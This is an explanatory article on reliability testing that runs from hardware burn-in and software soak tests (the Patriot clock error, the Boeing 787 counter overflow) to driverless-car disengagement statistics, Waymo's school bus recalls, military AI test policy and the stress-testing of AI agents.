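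The manufacturer could support a scale of five years by running ten pumps for about four years without a failure. That takes only about twice as many pump-hours as running 1,000 pumps for a week. A stress that speeds up the wear would save time, if engineers know how much faster the pumps wear under it. If a week under stress caused 18 months of wear, as in the earlier example with heat, two or three of the 1,000 pumps would probably fail.

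## What changes when the thing tested is software?

Copies of a program are identical, so burn-in has no weak copies to remove. A fault in the code is a design fault, and every copy will fail under the input or internal state that triggers the fault. Running a program for a long time before release is still worthwhile, because the effects of some faults take hours or months to build up, and engineers can fix the faults they find.

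### A thousand copies can be a single test

Suppose the maker of the telephone switches burns in 1,000 of them with the same simulated calls. This amounts to 1,000 tests of the circuit boards, because each board has its own solder joints, but only one test of the call-handling program, because every switch runs the same program on the same calls. If the program drops any call that a subscriber transfers twice, and the simulation includes no such call, all 1,000 switches will pass the test and then drop those calls in service.

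The extra copies are useful if each one handles different calls. Their runs then add up, as they did for the ten units that tested a shared design. Repeating the same calls can also reveal new faults that depend on timing, such as one that appears only when two signals arrive within a millisecond of each other.

Software always fails in the same circumstances, but it can still have a failure rate because nobody knows when those circumstances will occur. Littlewood (2005) makes this point in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, placing the uncertainty in the inputs. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, define a fault's failure rate as the combined rate at which the inputs that trigger it arrive. If three inputs trigger a fault and each arrives once in 1,000 hours on average, the program fails about every 333 hours.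 A customer who never supplies those inputs never sees the failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no way to convert a result from one environment to the other.

Software has no equivalent of the hot oven because programs fail from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress, so there is no acceleration factor to calculate. Engineers can assume that a shelf that holds ten kilograms will also hold nine, but they can't safely make the same assumption about untested cases in software. A program that works with eight or ten items in a list may still fail with nine.

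Hours can be a poor measure of how much a program has been tested, since an idle program processes no inputs. For AI systems, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests counting cycles of use or calls to the algorithm instead. Hours since the last restart still matter for faults that build up over time.

### What a soak test finds

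The data a running program keeps in memory can slowly degrade, even though the code doesn't wear out. Engineers call this software ageing and look for it with soak tests.

A memory leak is a common example. Suppose a server forgets to release 2 kilobytes of memory after each request and handles ten requests a second. It loses 72 megabytes an hour, so 8 gigabytes of spare memory last about 111 hours. A 24-hour soak test ends without a failure, but by then the server has lost 1.7 gigabytes. Engineers who only wait for a crash will miss the leak, which a plot of memory use would show.

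A counter can also exceed the largest number it can hold, like a car's odometer that goes back to zero, and small rounding errors can add up until a result is badly wrong. In both cases the program may seem to work until it has run for a certain time.

Restarting the program usually clears all of this, because it begins again with empty memory and a clock at zero. Switching off a worn pump does not reverse the wear. Regular restarts can therefore prevent failures caused by ageing, but they can also hide the fault from engineers who restart the program before every test.

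Some of these faults allow a kind of acceleration. Ten times as many requests make the leak appear ten times sooner, and an engineer who suspects a counter can set it close to its limit and watch what happens. But this works only for ageing the engineer has thought of.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have intercepted it had been running for over 100 hours and was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

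When the radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would be next and searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction required the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer converted with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion introduced a small error. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the error was proportional to the time on the clock. It was about one part in a million.

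| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the Patriot's range gate had shifted by half its size, and the system could no longer track a Scud. After 100 hours, the shift was about five times as large.

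The shift depends on the target's speed as well as the running time. The Army had designed the Patriot to protect Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving. After four hours, the gate for an aircraft at that speed would be off by only about 9 metres. In the Gulf, the Patriots stayed in place and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles per hour.

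No number of short runs would have revealed the danger, because each restart set the clock back to zero. Suppose the Army had recorded 1,000 runs of four hours each without a tracking failure. By the 3/T rule, those 4,000 failure-free hours would give at least a 93 percent chance of running for 100 hours without a failure, when the real chance was practically zero.

A soak test could have revealed the error without a missed missile, because the shift was already measurable after eight hours. Israeli forces found it this way, using data recorders. American commanders had declined to use the recorders because they feared an unexpected shutdown.

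The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not calculate how long the old version could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Until it arrived, restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small. The Project Office later carried out an endurance test to check that long runs caused no other problems.

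### The Boeing 787's generator control units

In the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then go into a failsafe mode and stop supplying power.

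The FAA did not say how the counter worked, but 248 days is what one would expect from a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second. Such a counter uses one bit for the plus or minus sign and has 31 left for the number, so it runs out after 2³¹ counts:

2³¹ × 0.01 s = 21,474,836 s, and 21,474,836 / 86,400 = 248.6 days.

The aircraft had four main control units, one for each engine-mounted generator. If four units fail independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing all four is one in a trillion. Running the same software on all of them can remove that protection entirely. If a crew powered up all four units at the same time, their counters would overflow together 248 days later, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control.

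The interim remedy, switching the aircraft off regularly, was cheap. The FAA estimated that each power-off would take one hour of work, or $85, and only 28 of the aircraft were on the US register. An aircraft that missed one power-off would reach only 240 days of continuous power before the next. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the regular power-off with new software for the control units.

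### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The 787's counter would have overflowed on a predictable day. Many other faults occur only with a rare combination of inputs, and longer testing may never trigger them. The best-known evidence is a 1984 study in which Edward Adams of IBM examined the faults in nine large software systems over many years of use.

According to *Software Metrics Programs*, a 1999 guide to measuring software quality, about 34 percent of the known faults in each system caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running, on average. Less than 2 percent caused a failure at least once in five years, but these faults caused the frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini also put the share of 5,000-year faults at about a third, but Littlewood put it at more than 60 percent in a later talk.

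Adams could observe such rare faults only because thousands of customers ran the same software. A manufacturer with a few test machines has little chance of finding them.

| Average running time between failures from one fault | Chance of triggering it in 1 month | In 1 year | In 100 machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.7% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 50 years | 0.17% | 2% | 86% |
| 5,000 years | 0.0017% | 0.02% | 2% |

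These chances apply when the test inputs resemble real use. Deliberately testing unusual inputs might reveal some of the faults much sooner.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years. Together they make a single machine fail about once in five years, which most users would accept. Finding half of them by ordinary running would take about 3,500 machine-years. A single fault that causes a failure every month causes 60 times as many failures as all 1,000 combined, and a few months of testing will probably reveal it.

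Software can therefore be quite reliable despite having many faults. Littlewood estimates that Windows XP had over a million, yet the average time between Windows failures had grown from 300 hours with Windows 95 and 98 to about 3,000. A rare fault can still be dangerous. If a fault appears on average once in 5,000 years of use on one machine, it will appear about 20 times a year across 100,000 machines, and engineers learn little from testing about what those failures will do.

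Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from fixing the few frequent ones that customers found early. Once a program had accumulated hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install every available fix, because a fix could introduce new errors.

The number of faults found in testing is a weak predictor of the number of later failures. *Software Metrics Programs* describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80 percent of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. A module may have many early faults because it was tested thoroughly, or few later failures because it gets little use.

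The mix of triggers can also change after release, as Chillarege and Bassin found in a large operating system over its first two years with customers (*Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, 1995). A test that represents the first month of use well may therefore be a poor guide to the second year.

### Reliability growth models

A software fault stays in the program until someone fixes it, so a program that nobody corrects will keep failing at the same rate under the same use. If engineers fix the cause of each failure as they test, the gaps between failures grow longer. A reliability growth model uses these gaps to estimate how reliable the program has become.

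The mathematics resembles that of the mixed batch, except that the population is the faults in one program rather than the units in a batch. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so engineers remove them first and the rare ones remain.

Bishop and Bloomfield used this idea to derive an upper limit on the program's failure rate. A fault with rate λ has a chance e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after t hours of use. On average, it therefore contributes

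λ·e^(−λt)

to the failure rate at that point. A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly fixed it, and a rare one contributes little because it is rare. The largest contribution comes from a fault with λ = 1/t, and it equals 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours is therefore at most

N/(e·t).

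For example, a program that starts with 100 faults should fail at most about once every 272 hours after 10,000 hours of use. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million hours would take about 37 million hours of use. Identical copies help because 100,000 customers can accumulate that much use in about 15 days, and each fix can go to all of them.

The limit depends on the assumptions that customers keep using the program in the same way, that fixing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others, and that engineers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. If a fault has to cause d failures before engineers find it, the limit rises to N·d/(e·t).

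Engineers also need to know N, which is harder. According to Littlewood, one fault per 1,000 lines of code is first class even in safety-critical industries, while commercial software has about 30. A program of 100,000 lines could therefore start with 100 faults or 3,000. After 10,000 hours, the guaranteed average time between failures is 272 hours if it started with 100 faults, but only 9 hours if it started with 3,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard whose drafters refused to give guidance on predicting reliability from development data because they had no confidence in the results of available methods.

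Bishop and Bloomfield checked the formula against an experiment with three programs that had 31 distinct faults between them. Most times between failures were longer than the minimum the formula predicted. This is encouraging, but they used the number of faults the experiment had revealed, which a manufacturer wouldn't know in advance.

Other models give a best estimate instead of a limit. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) sorts software reliability models into seven broad categories. Littlewood and Strigini don't think any single model can be trusted in every case, so they suggest applying several to a program's failure data and checking which have predicted best so far.

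Even with a good model, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. By then, the total testing time was about 70 times the estimated average time to failure. If Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions hold, this ratio means the program started with at least 190 faults, so at least 60 would have remained.

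### What happens to the evidence after an update?

As with the driverless cars, a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and an update delivers that fault to every copy. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing it cause a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula shows how much of the earlier evidence could still apply after an update, in a favourable case. Suppose the program with 100 original faults has run for 10,000 hours when an update adds two more. Those hours still count for the original faults but not for the new ones. After another 100 hours, the original faults contribute at most 0.0036 failures an hour and the new ones at most 0.0074. The guaranteed average time between failures has dropped from 272 hours to 91. By 1,000 hours after the update, it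 is back up to about 245.

This calculation assumes that the update leaves the old faults as rare as before. But a new feature may send many more inputs through code that customers rarely used, and a fault that was harmless for years can start causing failures every day. Engineers can keep more of the old evidence if they understand exactly what the update changed.

Regression testing recovers some of the evidence lost when software is updated. Engineers rerun the tests that the earlier version passed to check that the update hasn't broken anything. If 10,000 independent tests resemble real use and all of them pass, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.03 percent on the chance that the update has broken the handling of a typical input. That limit would be too low if the programmers had adjusted the update until these particular tests passed.

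Rerunning old tests provides no new evidence about the faults that were already there. In the experiment with 31 faults, the testers repeated all the earlier tests after every correction. Bishop and Bloomfield left these repeats out of the usage time, except where they revealed a fault that a correction had introduced. Regression tests also tend to be short, so a new version needs its own soak test. The Patriot's software changed six times during the Gulf conflict, and a quick check of each version would not have shown how it behaved after 100 hours of running.

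A company can also release the update to a small share of its customers first. Suppose a million customers use a program around the clock, and 1 percent of them get the new version for a day. If none of these 10,000 copies fails, the company has 240,000 failure-free hours on real inputs and can claim with 95 percent confidence that the program fails less often than once per 80,000 hours. If many copies fail, the company can withdraw the update before the other 99 percent receive it.

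Early release works best when failures are easy to notice and do little harm, and when the first customers use the program much as later customers will. It is much harder to justify for software that controls an aircraft. It also can't replace a soak test, because running 10,000 copies for one day each would not reveal a counter that overflows on day 248.

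## How are driverless vehicles and military autonomous systems tested before fielding?

Developers of driverless vehicles start with simulation and closed tracks, then test on public roads with a person at the wheel, and finally open a small driverless service, which they later expand. Armed forces check a new system against its specification, then have ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange. Most of this testing examines how the software makes decisions, which is the same in every copy, so only a small part of the testing resembles burn-in.

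### From simulation to driverless service

In simulation, engineers can repeat a rare and dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, thousands of times and vary the child's speed or the light slightly each time. They can also introduce faults on purpose. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a study in which engineers injected errors into the parts of a simulated driving system that detect objects and work out the car's position. Errors in one part led to errors in others, so models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results less well. Engineers therefore can't safely estimate such a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts.

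On a closed track, engineers use real sensors and brakes. They may find that low sun blinds a camera, or that wet brakes respond more slowly than they did in simulation. Testing then moves to public roads, where a safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take control. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), some developers save recordings from moments when the software's decision differs from the driver's. They retrain the software on these recordings and add the situations to their simulations, so simulation continues long after the cars reach the road.

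When a company removes the safety driver, it usually limits the service to certain streets and conditions at first. Each time it adds new ones, the earlier miles become weaker evidence of the service's reliability, as in the calculation for a car moving to a second city.

| Stage | What it mainly tests | What resembles burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Judgement in rare or dangerous situations | Long runs that expose software ageing |
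| Closed track | Sensors, brakes and staged hazards | Early hardware faults in prototypes |
| Public roads with a safety driver | Judgement in ordinary traffic | Hours of running on each car's sensors and wiring |
| Limited driverless service | The whole service, including remote staff | Very little |
| Expansion | Judgement in new places | Checks on newly built cars |

Suppose a company receives 100 cars and drives each one 500 miles. A car with a loose connector or a badly mounted sensor may fail, and the company can repair it before it carries passengers. This burns in the hardware of all 100 cars, but if they all follow the same route, it tests their software little more than driving one car would, as with the telephone switches.

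### What do disengagements measure?

Since 2014, California has let companies test driverless cars on its public roads with a person in the driver's seat. It requires them to report every disengagement, which happens when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because the driver needs to take over to stay safe. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used these reports to measure the reliability of cars from the four companies that tested most between December 2017 and November 2019.

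Their model gives each car a disengagement rate of

λ₀(t) · x(t),

where x(t) is the car's mileage on day t and λ₀(t) is the rate per mile for the company's technology at that time. If the technology improves, λ₀(t) falls. Because nobody knows what shape the fall should have, they compared three standard curves from software reliability with a more flexible one. They also allowed for some cars being worse than others. According to Pan and colleagues, this analysis found improvement at some of the companies.

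Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements more simply, using each company's monthly totals:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt).

A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. The ranges in the last column follow from their standard errors.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
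| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 0.19 million | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 0.10 million | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, but Waymo's result depends on how much the monthly counts vary by chance. If disengagements happen independently, the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value. Pan and colleagues checked this by calculating

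φ = [Σ (y − μ)²/μ] / d,

where y is the actual count in a month, μ is the expected count, and d is the number of months minus the two quantities the model estimates. If only chance is at work, φ should be about 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the counts varied about twice as much as the simple model assumes. The standard error of β has to grow by the square root of 2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's β of −0.021 is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

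A fall of 2.1 percent a month adds up to about 40 percent over 24 months, but the data are compatible with anything from a 72 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. Waymo may well have improved, and it already had the lowest rate of the four. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor in such a case rather than claiming progress.

The table is a poor guide to which company had the best technology. Zoox's disengagement rate was seven times Waymo's, but Zoox was testing in downtown San Francisco, where driving is hard. A company's rate could rise even as its software improves if it moves its cars from quiet suburbs to a city centre. The rate also depends on the safety drivers, because a cautious driver takes over more often. If the car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't react, there is no disengagement to report.

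Companies can still use disengagements to plan tests, as Zheng and colleagues did with Waymo's data. Their plans specify the number of cars, the length of the test and the maximum number of disengagements allowed. A longer test that allows some disengagements can give good cars a better chance of passing. Suppose the highest acceptable rate is 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. A car with half that rate has a 22 percent chance of passing a zero-failure test, as calculated earlier. If the test instead covers 170,000 miles and allows up to ten disengagements, that car has a 76 percent chance of passing, while a car at the limit still has only a 5 percent chance.

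Zheng and colleagues developed test plans for a constant rate and for a rate that falls as engineers update the software. The constant rate seems the safer assumption for Waymo, because a car whose rate never falls could pass a test that assumes improvement.

### What can 100 million miles show?

Safety drivers prevent many crashes, so crashes become the main measure of safety once a company removes the safety driver. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to Government Technology.

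A distance of 100 million miles is a little over a third of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. That distance gives much more information about injuries, because human drivers would have about 77 reported injuries over it.

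In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers reported about 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact size is less certain because many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The comparison also covers only the places and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

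The choice of comparison matters even for a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street near her school, and she had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using a model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

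Waymo's comparison takes the 17 mph as given. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including their speed. A car braking equally hard over the same distance from 16 mph would have stopped or nearly stopped before reaching the child. So the car may have reacted better than a person would have but still been going too fast for a street full of children.

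### Why did Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses?

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* begins its chronology with this incident and traces the fault to software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August.

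The software was supposed to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, it could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and drive it on to clear the road. A driver should wait for a school bus and also avoid blocking one, but the software sometimes gave priority to not blocking the bus when it should have waited.

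Like any design fault, this one was in every copy of the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about an earlier fault in Waymo's software, estimates that all 1,212 vehicles it lists have the defect.

A fault like this can be too rare for a short test to find. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000. A test with 300 stopped buses would have a 74 percent chance of missing the fault, but a fleet that meets 3,000 a week would illegally pass about three of them weekly. That scale is realistic, since Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters each week.

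NHTSA began investigating on 17 October 2025, citing media reports, and estimated that Waymo's fleet had 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. A week later, NHTSA asked the company about 19 violations that the Austin, Texas, school district had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses.

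On 5 December Waymo announced a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent software fixes were enough and refused to suspend the service. But its vehicles kept passing school buses illegally. By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations in all, and schools in Atlanta had counted nine since the previous May.

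At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The software had requested help when it needed it, so a test of the software alone could have counted this as a success.

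In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

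This is encouraging, but the period includes a long summer holiday. If there were about 20 weeks of school without a citation, the rate could still be as high as about five citations per 36-week school year under the 3/T rule. Police also issue citations only for recorded violations, and in Austin the recordings came from cameras mounted on the buses.

Waymo had no reports of collisions from passing the buses, so these violations need not affect its crash statistics. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that protects children. Regulators therefore need to test for specific dangerous mistakes as well as count crashes. Two further recalls in 2026 concerned other driving errors. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described Waymo cars that might slow for a flooded road but not stop. In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle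 to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covered 3,871 vehicles.

### Developmental and operational testing

The US military traditionally divides testing into two phases. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical requirements and is safe to operate. In operational testing, an independent organisation has typical users carry out missions with it under conditions close to combat. According to the National Academies, an Air Force system that fails operational testing goes back to the developmental phase.

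Suppose the Army orders a reconnaissance drone that recognises vehicles. Developmental testers measure how long it flies and how many vehicles it identifies in a set of images. Operational testers give it to soldiers, who try to find camouflaged trucks in the rain while somebody jams the radio link. A drone can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Neither test removes badly made drones, so the manufacturer still has to screen each one.

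The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets further requirements for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The design has to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Senior officials review most such weapons before development starts and again before fielding. The directive also requires retesting after changes to the system, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials.

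AI makes it harder to keep the two phases of testing separate. Engineers have to retrain a model when conditions change, so a system in service may need developmental testing again. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and that the Department of Defense had not published formal guidance on testing AI. A testing official told their committee that the department did not yet have proven test designs for AI, and that an important open question was how much testing is enough.

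The committee recommended a short operational test of every substantial update to a safety-critical or lethal system before troops receive it. Testers could use a validated simulation, and later updates would usually need less testing than early ones. The committee had also seen software that cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, but this software measured the accuracy of models in isolation, mostly image-recognition models, and did not test how a whole system behaves.

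The department has since published an instruction on operational testing, DoDI 5000.98 (December 2024), and a companion manual, DoDM 5000.101, for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Testers also need to know which systems contain AI. When the Pentagon's AI office asked weapons programmes whether they used it, none said they did, although the office had counted several hundred. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, suspect that worries about budgets or politics played a part, but they also blame unclear definitions. To avoid arguing over definitions, *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the Pentagon list the characteristics that make a system hard to test and give extra resources and oversight to any programme that has them.

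### The dogfighting program that pilots switched off

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a program that could fly a fighter in a dogfight, and in simulation it easily beat a human pilot. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board who could switch it off and take control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the program no longer performed as it had in the simulator. Josh Wallin, who wrote a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report, said that pilots often switched the program off because of the new manoeuvres that had excited its developers.

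Some of the manoeuvres may have been dangerous in a real aircraft, and others may have been good tactics that looked alarming from the cockpit. A test that ends when the pilot takes over can't show which were which, and disengagement counts for driverless cars have the same weakness. Either way, the program wasn't ready for use, because a pilot who doesn't trust an autopilot will switch it off in combat too, however well it flies.

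CNAS therefore recommends that operators work with developers early on and that developers make the program's choices easier to understand. It also wants the department to check simulation tools against reality and share them with testers. Finally, it suggests adapting test safety rules for uncrewed aircraft. Losing one is expensive but doesn't kill a pilot, so testers can reasonably take more risks with it.

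### Is software reaching the field faster than anyone can test it?

Schmidt and Guertin (2026) argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the US military can now field new software faster than it can assess it. In 2024 the Navy updated a warship's combat software while the ship was at sea. Under its Replicator drone programme, the Pentagon awarded prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months.

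Modern weapons are hard to test partly because they depend on each other. A drone may need a satellite link, a command centre and a ship, and an update to any of them can break a connection. If 20 systems all exchange data, there are 190 pairs to test. If each system gets one update a month, testers have to recheck 19 connections after each update, which makes 380 checks a month, not counting tests for problems that involve three systems at once. Schmidt and Guertin report that troops have already received a drone that could not link with a Navy ship and an AI guidance system that failed under electronic jamming.

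Simulation could take over some of this work, but building a trustworthy simulator can take longer than building the weapon. The Pentagon needed one to test the F-35 fighter in scenarios too dangerous or expensive to stage. Its developers abandoned their first design. The second worked well, but it was ready only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The military could still fix the problems that operational testing then found, but at a higher cost than if it had found them earlier.

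The Pentagon has sharply cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing across the armed forces. Pentagon leaders argue that with fewer people, testers have to innovate, for example by automating more of their work. Schmidt and Guertin reply that the automated tools are still close to prototypes, so the cuts have come too early. Both men used to run the office, so they may overestimate its value. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the gap between fielding and testing was widening.

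Retraining AI in the field could create another problem, because units that retrain separately would end up with different software. A drone squadron's good results would then be weak evidence that the drones at another base are reliable, even if both squadrons started with the same model. The National Academies expect that some units will have to retrain and retest models themselves, because they won't always have a fast connection to a central facility. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI office, has suggested giving some members of each unit a special qualification for this testing.

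### Field early or test longer?

The best argument for fielding early is that some conditions occur only in real use. Porter and colleagues point out that some military systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. They propose treating these systems like medical residents. The military would first field only the least risky function, under supervision, and the system would also record what it would have done if allowed to do more. As that record improved, the system would get riskier tasks and less supervision.

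Delay can also cause harm. Shanahan warns that a military AI system that doesn't get regular updates can become worse than no system at all, because conditions change and opponents learn to deceive it. If a fleet of driverless cars that drives a billion miles a year really had half the death rate of human drivers, each year of delay would lead to about five more deaths.

Nobody can be sure in advance that fielding driverless vehicles will lower the death rate, and the people exposed to the risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Shanahan wants frequent updates, but he also thinks that fielding AI as fast as possible to keep ahead of China would be risky. The usual calculations assume that conditions in use resemble those in the test, but an enemy will look for situations in which the system fails and has good reason to make conditions differ from the test. Porter and colleagues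 therefore want testers to measure how quickly an enemy could find a way to exploit a system and how quickly its developers could respond.

The medical-resident approach has weaknesses too. A drone can record that it would have turned left, but not how an enemy would have reacted to the turn. Such records can reveal obvious mistakes, but they can't establish that a long series of decisions would have ended well. Supervision can also fail, as it did when the remote worker gave the Waymo car the wrong answer.

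Even so, gradual fielding seems better than a single decision to approve or reject a system, provided that somebody can restrict when, where and how it operates if problems appear. Schools in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for a few hours on school days, which would have left the company most of its service and most of its opportunity to learn. Waymo refused Austin's request, as it was free to do.

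## Can AI models and agents be burned in?

Developers find faults in AI models and agents by running them for a long time before release. But, as with other software, they can't use the run to separate good copies from bad ones. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools to search, send messages or change records. A trial period may show which tasks an agent can handle, but only if the agent performs the same task consistently.

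### What plays the part of heat?

Hong and colleagues distinguish three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system: more runs, harder or corrupted inputs, and a harsher environment. For example, an online shop could use any of these to test an agent that handles refunds.

The shop gets 200 refund requests a day, so its engineers can cover 100 days of work by running 20,000 recorded requests in one day, an acceleration factor of 100. The test would miss a fault that depends on real time passing, such as a password that expires after a month.

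The engineers can make the inputs harder by adding requests with wrong order numbers or contradictory instructions. They can make the environment harsher by renaming columns in the customer database or making the payment system time out. Pan and colleagues also describe a laboratory test that stressed an image classifier with misleading noise of a measured strength. The classifier's accuracy could fall under the noise and then recover as engineers retrained it.

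Engineers have no equivalent of the Arrhenius formula for these stresses. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 fails in ordinary use, and testers make one in five fail, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did. If the agent mishandles every failed call, its mistakes become 200 times as frequent. If it tries each call up to three times and goes wrong only when all three attempts fail, they become 8 million times as frequent, assuming the attempts fail independently. As with activation energy, this multiplier depends on how the failure happens, which the testers may not know.

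Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled the faults well. This is encouraging, but it could also mean that the screen was too weak. The researchers note that their changes to the environment covered only some of those an agent meets in practice.

### Translating reliability methods for agents

Pan and colleagues argue that engineers can keep most of their methods if they redefine the terms. The table compares the usual meanings for hardware with the paper's proposed meanings for agents.

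| Term | For hardware | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours of operation | Task-hours or tool calls |
| Stress | Heat, voltage, vibration | Rephrased requests, tool faults, misleading content |
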